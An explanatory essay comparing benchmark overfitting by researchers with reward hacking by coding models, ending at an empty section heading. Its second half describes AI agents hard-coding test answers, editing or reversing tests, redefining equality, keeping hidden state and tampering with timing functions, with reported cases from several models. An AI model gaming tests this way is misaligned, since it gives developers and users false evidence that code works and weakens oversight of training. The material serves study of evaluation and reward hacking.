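# Researchers who overfit benchmarks and coding models that game unit tests: are they the same failure?

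## Two ways to pass a test without doing the work

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a model that tells cats from dogs, a training procedure works through thousands of labelled pictures and adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. A model can do this by memorising the pictures, but then it will be useless on new ones. Researchers therefore train the model on some of the examples, the training data, and measure it on the rest, the test set. The test score estimates how well the model will do on new data.

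*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces what may be the first split between training and test data to a collection of 1,800 handwritten characters. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs gathered them from fifty people, using a scanner they designed in 1959. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, trained his program on forty of the writers and tested it on the other ten, and it got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation then reduced the error to 41.7% on the same split, so the two results could be compared directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models in this way. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, technology executives now recite their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

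The estimate is trustworthy only as long as nobody has used the test set to build or choose the model. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handbook, shows how someone can break this rule without meaning to cheat. In its example, an existing method gets 68% on 100 test items and yours gets 64%. Then you notice a setting you could change.

Suppose a team trains an image classifier with fifty different settings and scores each version on the test set. Suppose the settings make no difference, so every version would get 80% on an endless supply of new images. The test set has only 1,000 images, so the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If they vary independently, the highest of the fifty will on average be a little over two standard deviations too high, at nearly 83%. If the team reports 83%, the report will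 overstate the classifier's accuracy, even though each score was measured properly, because the team picked the highest one. The usual remedy is to choose the setting using a third portion of the data, the validation set, and then run only the chosen version on the test set, once.

In practice the inflation is smaller than this calculation implies. All fifty versions are tested on the same images, so an easy batch raises all their scores alike and gives none an advantage. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect in automated searches for good models and found that a bound using the same standard deviation was roughly five times too high. Teams also seldom choose all fifty settings in advance; they use each score to decide what to try next. Adaptive overfitting is a rise in test scores that occurs because earlier results on the same test set guided later choices.

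### Unit tests and graders

In programming, a unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. Programmers wrote unit tests to catch their own mistakes long before language models could write software. These tests now also help train those models.

Coding models learn through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The task, its tools and its grader make up an RL environment. For coding tasks, the grader often does little more than run the unit tests.

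Say the task is to write a function called is_prime, which should return True for prime numbers and False for all others. The only test checks that the input 7 gives True. The model writes:

```
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return True
    return False
```

The function passes the test, although it is wrong about every prime except 7. It is right about 8 and 9, and the grader gives it full marks, as it would a correct function. Training uses only those marks, so the model becomes slightly more likely to write similar code.

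A model that wrote "return True if the number is odd" would also pass, but would be wrong about 9. Most people would call that a mistake and the other a cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction. It used a language model to judge each edit that a coding agent made, and told the judge not to flag an ordinary implementation, even if it was wrong or incomplete. The instructions define a hack as code whose purpose is to pass the tests by some means other than a correct general solution.

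It is hard to tell the purpose of four lines of code just by reading them, so auditors look for signs that the code was written to fit the tests. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, extracts the numbers and strings from the submitted code and checks which of them also appear in the tests. The auditor then weighs each match, since a long checksum found in both is strong evidence and a 0 is none. If the code seems to single out an input, the auditor changes that input slightly and runs the code again. For the function above, trying 11 would be enough.

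### Four acts that go by the same names

People use "overfitting", "gaming" and "training on the test set" for what happened in these two examples, and for other things too. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, in a 1973 textbook that Hardt and Recht quote, used "training on the testing data" to mean repeatedly refining a program in response to its test results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites the same textbook for a different act, putting the benchmark's own data into the training data. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses "gaming" more broadly still, applying it to companies and citing the disputes over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and Meta's Llama 4 model as examples, though it concedes that widespread intent is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. It helps to distinguish four acts.

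The team with fifty settings selected on the test set. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or seeing the answers, since every score carries a little information about the test set. *ASIA* (2026) describes an AI agent that fits mathematical models to measurements of physical systems. The agent was forbidden to use the test results, but they were left in its log. The paper acknowledges that the agent may have reasoned from them anyway, and that careful human researchers are open to the same influence.

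Like human researchers, models can select on the test set when people use them to do research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole research projects. Neither used the test data during training, but both used test scores to choose which experiments to report, favouring strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) included a task in which the correct labels were coin flips, so only luck or misuse of the test set could raise a score above 50%. The agents could open the file of test labels but were told to use it only through the official scorer. They frequently read the labels anyway and used them to rank their candidate models.

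Most people who speak of contamination mean training on leaked answers, though the term covers the presence of any benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. This too can happen without bad intent, because developers gather training text from the public web, where benchmarks are posted. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having the answer key in advance. No one could tell them apart by score alone. Filtering out exact copies of the questions doesn't solve the problem. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a model of 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, to the level of GPT-4.

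Training on a test's answers is something developers do, because a model does not ordinarily choose its own training data. But a model with tools can similarly look up the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found OpenAI's o3 model downloading a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix, which already contained the fix. People can also supply answers at that stage. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, report that the developers of one entry on a public leaderboard covertly gave their model answers, which they distinguish from a model cheating of its own accord.

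Special-casing means writing code that gives the right answer only for the inputs the tests use. The is_prime function is an example of hard-coding, the plainest form. TestJack's list includes less obvious forms, such as code that converts every failure, whatever its cause, into the error message the test expects. A human programmer can special-case as easily as a model can, but a researcher who trains an image classifier has no easy way to do it except by adding a table of answers in front of the classifier.

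Test tampering leaves the code wrong and changes the test. In the example, the model would delete the line that checks 7, or rewrite it to accept whatever the function returns. This requires write access to the test files or the grader, which coding agents often have. CAISI caught several models editing tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past software bugs, by changing the expected outputs or skipping the tests that failed. The edits didn't affect the scores, because the scoring system restores the original files before it grades. A researcher could also alter the answer key of a public benchmark, but that would be fraud, and a rival with the original key and access to the model could expose it.

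Special-casing and test tampering are both reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader by means its designer did not intend. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes both easy for a coding agent, checks whether the test files have changed, runs the code on tests the agent has not seen, and uses a language model to judge the code. A changed test file reveals tampering immediately. Special-casing leaves the test files intact, so detecting it requires new inputs or a careful reading of the code. In unambiguous cases, the language-model judge did so well that the unseen tests added very little.

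Angulo and colleagues sort such cases by asking whether the act changed what information the system had about the answer or what the scorer did with an answer already fixed. Leaked answers are an information problem, and tampering is a scorer problem. Special-casing is harder to place. The model is allowed to see that 7 should give True, since the test is there for it to read, and the scorer works as designed. The fault is that the test uses one input to represent all numbers. CAISI classes hard-coding as grader gaming, a scorer problem, because "fix the issue" and "pass the unit tests" are different instructions and the grader can check only the second.

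There is also some disagreement about whether intent matters. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a summary of CAISI's findings, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the measurement is no longer valid. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the model was trying to do, whereas the judge that looks for code with the *purpose* of passing the tests needs some view of the model's intent.

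### What is in dispute

Goodhart's law is the idea that most often links the researchers to the models. Named after a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart in a 1975 article on monetary policy, it is best known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure tracks what people care about under the conditions in which they first noticed the link, and targeting the measure changes those conditions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists benchmark scores and unit tests together as examples of proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want.

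People can also come to care about the measure itself. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified outside metric, such as a step count or a law school ranking, replaces a person's or a group's own richer values. The term doesn't cover someone who uses the step count as a tool and occasionally checks whether it is doing any good.

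Whether the two failures are the same involves two questions. The first is whether they share a mechanism, so that the score stops reflecting real ability for the same reason when a team keeps the luckiest of fifty settings as when reinforcement learning makes the seven-only is_prime more likely. If they do, what statisticians have learned about test sets should help predict how coding models behave, and remedies for one failure should also work on the other. The second question is whether the researchers' failure helps cause the models'. A metric-captured developer, meaning a person or company that treats a benchmark score as the goal and no longer as evidence about the goal, might build RL environments with weak graders, or release the highest-scoring model without checking how it got its score. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because failures with the same mechanism could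 arise separately, and one failure could contribute to another that works quite differently.

There are three main views on these questions. The first is that both failures consist of optimising a proxy, which a person does in one case and a training procedure does in the other. The second is that the resemblance is superficial. The third, which is compatible with either of the others, is a causal claim that developers fixated on metrics tend to build and reward models that game tests.

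## How researchers tune to test sets, and how much it inflates their results

All three views assume that researchers tune to their test sets, and many do so openly. The organisers of ImageNet, the image classification benchmark that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, withhold the labels of the official test set, so researchers report accuracy on the validation set, and many also use it to choose their settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists some well-known examples. The official ImageNet sample code for PyTorch, a popular programming library, tests the model on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The developers of RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, kept the version that scored highest on the validation part of a language benchmark and reported that score.

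Textbooks forbid this, and there is a mathematical reason for the ban.

### Why reuse should be dangerous

Take a test set of n items and one model that someone chose before looking at them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far luck can push the model's score from its true accuracy. The chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives

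ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 test items, 1,000 models and a 5% risk, ε is 2.3 percentage points. It is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million. Testing more models raises ε only slightly because k, the number of models, is inside a logarithm. But the formula holds only if researchers chose all the models before seeing any scores.

Researchers who design each model after seeing the last one's score break that condition, and Hardt and Recht explain how this changes the calculation. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right. A researcher who reacts to the score might build a different second model for each of those values, and a different third model for each pair of scores. The bound now has to cover all the models the researcher might have built, as many as (n + 1)^k. The logarithm of that number is k·ln(n + 1), so k is no longer inside the logarithm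 and the possible error grows with √k. In the example, the bound rises from 2.3 points to 68, which is too large to be useful.

A bound can be far too pessimistic, so it matters whether anyone can actually produce a large error. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an easy way to do it. Suppose that a competition asks for a yes or no on each of the 10,000 items, and that entrants submit lists of answers and see their scores. One entrant does the following:

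1. Submit 1,000 lists of coin flips.
2. Write down the scores, nearly all of which will fall between 49% and 51%.
3. Throw away every list that scored below 50%.
4. Make a final list by taking a majority vote of the remaining lists on each item.

The remaining lists average about 50.4% correct. The vote combines the tiny advantages of some 500 lists, so the final list will score about 57%. Starting with 10,000 lists instead of 1,000 would raise its score to about 71%. On new items it would still get 50%, because it is made entirely from coin flips. Only the last submission used the earlier scores.

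The error in this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.32, so people may quote an error of about 30 points, compared with about 2 for models fixed in advance. The 30 points is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula leaves out a constant factor. For this attack, that factor is a little under a quarter, which brings the error down to about 7 points.

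### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with the rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle ranks entrants on a public leaderboard using part of the test set while a contest is running, and uses the rest for the final ranking. In the simulation, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 answers. The coin-flip entry's score rose steadily on those 4,000 and stayed at 50% on the other 8,000.

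Their remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Most of the coin-flip lists would then leave the displayed score unchanged, so the attacker could not tell the slightly lucky lists from the slightly unlucky ones.

The proof relies on a limit to how many times an entrant can improve. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.05 an entrant can improve at most about twenty times, however many lists they submit. This limits the number of models they could have built in response to the scores, so the error bound again depends on k only through a logarithm. The error is at most about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant. If the constant is 1, this is about 12 points in the example, which is more than the attack actually inflated the score. The guarantee is still useful because it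 hardly grows with more submissions, and a million would raise it only to 13 points. In the simulation, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee, and the bias stayed within what luck alone would produce among that many random lists.

An organiser also has to choose the margin, but Blum and Hardt give a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically by testing whether the new submission beats the old best by more than chance would explain. People with several accounts are harder to deal with. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

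Blum and Hardt note that a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is already doing roughly what their Ladder algorithm does. If most researchers do this, overfitting might be mild even if no one enforces rules against it.

### What happened to the old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether a decade of reuse had spoiled two famous test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They made new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same sources and giving labellers the original instructions. Students had labelled the original CIFAR-10, so two of the researchers, both graduate students, labelled the new version. The team then ran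 old and new models on the new pictures.

Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The drops were far larger than chance could explain with test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images, and they looked like the overfitting that the theory predicts.

But the most recent models lost the least accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set. If overfitting had caused the drops, they should have lost the most, since they came at the end of the longest period of tuning. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network called cudaconvnet fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their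 candidate images, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original ImageNet test set.

This is good evidence against overfitting that built up year after year, but weaker evidence against a small inflation shared by all the models, which would lower every score on the new images by the same amount without changing the slope.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in a large number of Kaggle contests, according to a summary in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), even though entrants had repeatedly scored their models on the public test set. Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a single contest on photo quality, with 200 teams and about 1,800 submissions. The leading entries did slightly *worse* on the public part of the test set than on the hidden part, by an amount that chance could explain.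 Schneider and colleagues studied automated searches for good settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them. Overtuning occurs when a search settles on a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already tried.

The bad case did not happen partly because real models are very similar to one another. Hardt and Recht point out that a better classifier usually gets right what a worse one gets right, plus some harder images. The voting attack depends on lists whose mistakes are unrelated. Publishing habits also help, since researchers have trouble publishing a model that does not clearly beat the previous best. Hardt and Recht don't think these two mechanisms explain everything.

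### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The replication studies had to infer the effect of tuning from models other people had built. Fregonara and colleagues (October 2026) produced the effect deliberately. In each run, they split the data afresh and trained thirty versions of a model with randomly chosen settings. They picked the version with the best validation score, as textbooks advise, and also the version with the best test score. The difference between their test scores is what a researcher gains by tuning to the test set. They did thirty runs for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 versions in total.

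The table gives the results, smallest dataset first. A model "overtakes" if its average score passes that of a model that ranked above it under honest tuning.

| Benchmark | Examples available | Gain from test tuning, in points | Models that overtake if only they tune on the test set | Models that overtake if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
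| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Test tuning raised the average score in each of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but in 35 of them the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation from one run to the next. The gains were largest where data was scarce, as expected if they come from luck. On CIFAR-10, both ways of choosing picked the same version in nearly half of the runs, so test tuning gained nothing in those runs. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 winners on the new images that Recht's team had collected, and the test-tuned versions had no advantage beyond noise.

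The last two columns matter more to leaderboard readers. When only one model was tuned to the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival, but when every model was tuned, only 2 did, and both times the two models were too close to tell apart. The top model stayed the same on every benchmark.

These numbers probably understate what a determined person could gain, because the thirty settings were chosen at random, without using earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that a researcher or AI agent who studies each score before deciding what to try next could gain more, but they have not seen such methods used for test tuning in practice. Their experiment is the best available measurement of the kind of tuning found in published code.

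### Rankings survive, if everyone cheats equally

Moritz Hardt, in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that a benchmark's main scientific contribution is its ranking of models. Rankings replicate from one dataset to another, but absolute scores do not. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 mostly do well on ImageNet, and those that do well on ImageNet do well on many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

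On this argument, a buyer can't predict much about a model's accuracy on their own photographs from its 83% accuracy on ImageNet, but it will probably still beat a model that scored 78%. Hardt can therefore accept nearly every complaint about benchmarks and still hold that they worked. The results of Recht's team fit this argument well, since every score dropped but the ranking barely changed.

The argument assumes that competitors are on a roughly equal footing, and an audit of drug-discovery leaderboards illustrates what happens when they are not. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 leaderboards for models that predict how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to a chemical, known in the field as ADMET properties. The test answers are public. Koleiev and colleagues built one set of models without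 tuning on the test data, and a second set using the test data to choose the input features and settings.

Models tuned without the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while test-tuned models reached it on 10 and took first place on 5. Test tuning moved the entry from 14th to first on a leaderboard for predicting how fast liver tissue clears a drug. The entry stayed 21st on a leaderboard for predicting how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream.

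Koleiev and colleagues also found the problem in real entries. Two models by the same author, ranked first and second on their respective leaderboards, had used some of the test molecules during tuning. A wrong function call had reshuffled all the data, apparently by accident. After they corrected it, the models fell to third and eighth.

Several authors work for Receptor.AI and present their own honestly tuned models as examples of good practice, so they have some interest in finding fault with the leading models. Their test tuning also went beyond keeping the best of thirty random settings, yet the resulting models reached the top three less often than MapLight, an openly available model that did so on 17 of the 22 leaderboards with the same input features every time. Test tuning can greatly improve a mediocre model's ranking, but it does not explain which models do well across most leaderboards.

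### Why language models changed this

Hardt thinks that language models weaken his case. With ImageNet, everyone trained on the same pictures, but outsiders usually can't find out what text a language model was trained on. One model may have trained on many more questions like those in the test than another. Hardt compares them to a weak student who crammed for the exam and a strong one who did not. Their ranking then partly reflects how much of this training each had. He suggests briefly training every model on the same practice material before testing, to even out their preparation.

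Contamination can inflate a score far more than selection can. Random variation in the scores limits how much selection can inflate them, but training on the answers can take a model close to a perfect score. When Fregonara and colleagues trained their models directly on the test data to see how much they could overfit, every model got at least 98.9% right.

Developers now test a language model on dozens of tasks and combine the results into one ranking, which adds another weakness. According to Hardt, adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place, assuming that training on a task raises the model's score on it as far as possible. If the benchmark averages the scores, the typical model would need training on 16 of the 57 subjects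 in MMLU, or 13 of the 24 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. If the benchmark instead ranks models by how often they beat each other, the numbers rise to about 45 and 22. Nobody can say how many developers have done this, because the makers of the leading closed models keep their training data secret.

Selection on the test set has also returned on a larger scale. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score, and companies advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and the paper found no academic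 laboratory that had tested any privately.

To measure how much scores vary by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is noise. When a company tests many versions and publishes only the best, this noise inflates the published score. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

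Private testing also gives companies training data, since they can keep the questions visitors ask their models. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data helped little on other tasks.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" acknowledges that most of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They also could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much selection raised Meta's published result. But it is well documented that access was unequal, so some companies could select and others could not. Equal cheating leaves a ranking more or less intact, whereas nearly half the models in the Delft experiment overtook a rival under unequal conditions.

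Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to the page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's reasons were that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and that many of the tests that it audited rejected correct solutions. These faults make each other worse, because a test that accepts only the original programmer's fix favours a model that has memorised that fix over one that solves the problem from scratch.

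Tuning on the test set inflated scores on the image benchmarks of the 2010s, but usually by a point or two at most, and by less on large test sets. Readers could still trust the ranking of the models. Inflated scores are a serious problem for language models. A gap of a few points between two companies' models may reflect leaked questions or unpublished attempts, and outsiders often can't check. Most of this inflation comes from training on test material and choosing which results to publish, rather than from the adaptive overfitting that worried theorists.

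## How coding models learn to special-case and weaken unit tests

A researcher who tunes to a test set reads a score, thinks about it and decides what to try next. In reinforcement learning, a formula replaces that thinking. It turns the grader's scores into small changes to the model without taking into account how each attempt earned its score.

### One training step

A model might make eight attempts at a hard problem, with a grader that gives 1 to code that passes every unit test and 0 to anything else. The model tries to solve the problem in the first seven attempts and fails, then special-cases the tests in the eighth and passes.

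A common way to train on such scores is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives two versions of the formula. In the simpler one, an attempt's "advantage" is

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The average reward here is 1/8 = 0.125, so the special-cased attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, and each honest failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. Training then makes the text of each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. The model becomes more likely to special-case and less likely to write code like the seven honest attempts, even if one of them had only a single wrong line.

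The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 here, so the advantages become +2.65 and −0.38. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that this division magnifies rare successes. If only one attempt in a hundred passed, it would get an advantage of about 10.

If the eighth attempt had also been honest and failed, all eight rewards and advantages would have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. This is common on hard problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set within sixteen tries. On the rest, a single cheat would have provided the only training signal.

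The same cheat gains little on an easy problem. Suppose six honest attempts pass, one cheat passes and one attempt fails. The average score is 0.875, so each passing attempt gets +0.125. The cheat gets a seventh of what it got on the hard problem, and the honest solutions together get six times as much as the cheat.

The table shows what happens on the hard problem as cheating spreads, assuming that only cheats pass.

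| Cheats among the eight attempts | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest failure | Total push towards cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The training push toward cheating grows until half the model's attempts are cheats, so cheating spreads faster and faster at first. The push stops only when every attempt is a cheat, and by then nothing pushes the model back toward honest solutions. Even if it later found one, that solution would score 1, the same as the cheats, and have no advantage over them.

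The model has to produce its first cheat by chance. If one attempt in a hundred is a cheat, about one in thirteen groups of eight attempts will contain at least one. *SimHack* (2026) measures this starting rate by sampling up to 1,024 attempts at each problem before training begins. Its training environments contain a deliberate loophole that lets the model earn full reward by satisfying a weaker check instead of solving the problem.

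A model can learn to game unit tests without having a high score as its goal, though some models may develop that goal. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes write out their plan to game the tests. Rogero reprints notes that OpenAI models wrote during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

Direct evidence shows that training rewards such attempts. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on many kinds of task at once, found its models earning reward by copying existing fixes from a software project's saved history, or finished code from leftover copies of the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. The cheating also carries over to new problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models where they could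 cheat, then tested them on LeetCode, a collection of interview-style programming problems. Depending on the model, 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

### Hard problems and faulty tests

A faulty test has the same effect as a very hard problem, because even good honest attempts fail. If a test checks for the wrong answer, a correct program scores 0 and a program that special-cases the wrong answer scores 1. Training then makes the model less likely to write the correct program.

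*EvilGenie* tests how models behave in this situation, using 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent gets a folder containing the problem, a solution file to fill in, most of the test cases and the script that runs them, and can edit all of these. Nine of the problems have tests that are faulty or too strict. Some tests accept only one of several correct answers, and others contain cases that break the problem's rules.

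Three commercial coding agents tried each problem once. They hard-coded answers in 4 of 435 attempts at the sound problems and in 9 of 27 attempts at the faulty ones. Nine faulty problems is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be luck. It would be harsh to call all nine hard-coded attempts dishonest, because *EvilGenie* acknowledges that some of the faulty problems are nearly impossible to pass any other way. But a model trained on those problems would be rewarded only for hard-coding.

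Developers can reduce the effect of wrong tests by giving partial credit. *X-Coder* (2026), which trained a model on contest problems with eight attempts at each, found that 5.27% of the expected outputs in its tests were wrong. Its reward was the fraction of tests passed, so one wrong output lowered a correct program's reward only slightly. All eight attempts also faced the same tests, so an error that lowered every score equally lowered the group average too and canceled out when each score was compared with that average. The error does not cancel out if a cheating program matches the wrong output and a correct program doesn't.

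If models learn to cheat mainly where honest work fails, they should cheat more on harder tasks once trained. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this on three puzzle games, each with five difficulty levels and built-in ways to cheat. In Wordle, for instance, the harder levels allowed fewer guesses. For most of the five models and most of the games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. The evidence from programming tasks is less consistent.

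### Tests that no honest program can pass

Cheats are hard to count on ordinary coding problems because most passes are honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gets around this by altering the unit tests of existing problems so that they contradict the written description. For a function that identifies primes, an altered test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. The agent is told to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass is therefore a cheat, and a model that always followed the instructions would score 0%.

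The researchers had a language model alter the tests for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. In the "one-off" sets, it changed one expected output. In the "conflicting" sets, it added a second test that required a different output for the same input, so no ordinary program could pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers then ran the altered tests on the original programmers' fix and on the unfixed code, and discarded any task where either version passed.

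GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on 2.9% (three) of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. All these rates are for 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced.

A likely reason for the difference between 76% and 2.9% is that SWE-bench tasks involve large programs with long histories, where a test that contradicts the bug report can look like a clue to what the maintainers want. In one task, the agent had to replace two outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required an outdated one. Claude Opus 4.1 made its code prefer the outdated name and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, so some of the 76% may be misunderstanding too. The agents also had more tools on SWE-bench, but this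 is a less likely reason for the difference because, according to *EvilGenie*, GPT-5's rate on the altered LiveCodeBench problems was around 0% even with the full set of tools.

*EvilGenie* also objects that many of the cheats in ImpossibleBench correct a test that really is wrong, which a programmer's colleagues might welcome if nobody had forbidden it. The instructions did forbid it, so the benchmark measures disobedience well, but it measures less well how often a model would fake a solution to a problem it could have solved.

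### Four ways to cheat

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats into four kinds, and models from different developers used them in quite different proportions. The simplest kind was tampering with the tests. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 encountered an incorrect check, it reversed the check and added a comment explaining why the reversed version was right. Other models special-cased the exact situation in the test.

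Redefining comparison is a less obvious method. A unit test usually checks whether an output equals the expected value, and in Python a programmer can define what "equals" means for a new type of object. One altered test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 made the value an object that counts as equal to any text, so both checks passed.

Code can also keep hidden state, meaning that it stores information between calls. It might count its calls and return a different answer the second time, which passes a test that makes the same call twice and expects two different answers. OpenAI's o3 used a variant on a test that expected two objects to be unequal at first and equal later. The test compared the objects for size between the two equality checks, and o3 wrote code that changed the rule for equality as soon as a size comparison occurred.

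A model can obey a ban on editing the tests and still game them by redefining comparison or keeping hidden state. Checking whether the test files have changed will not reveal either trick.

Some models interfere with the code around the tests. Zhong and colleagues cite a case, reported by the evaluation organisation METR, in which o3 tampered with the timing function to mislead a scoring system. One loophole in *SimHack* lets the model supply its own version of the function that runs the tests.

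Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier, the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues expected. This seems to contradict the puzzle games, but there a harder level makes honest play less likely to succeed. In ImpossibleBench honest work never succeeds, so a harder task only means that the model must understand more of the program before it can cheat. *Countdown-Code* found that models cheated less on LeetCode than on an easier set of problems, and similarly attributes this to the cheats being harder to carry out.

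### Asking a model not to cheat

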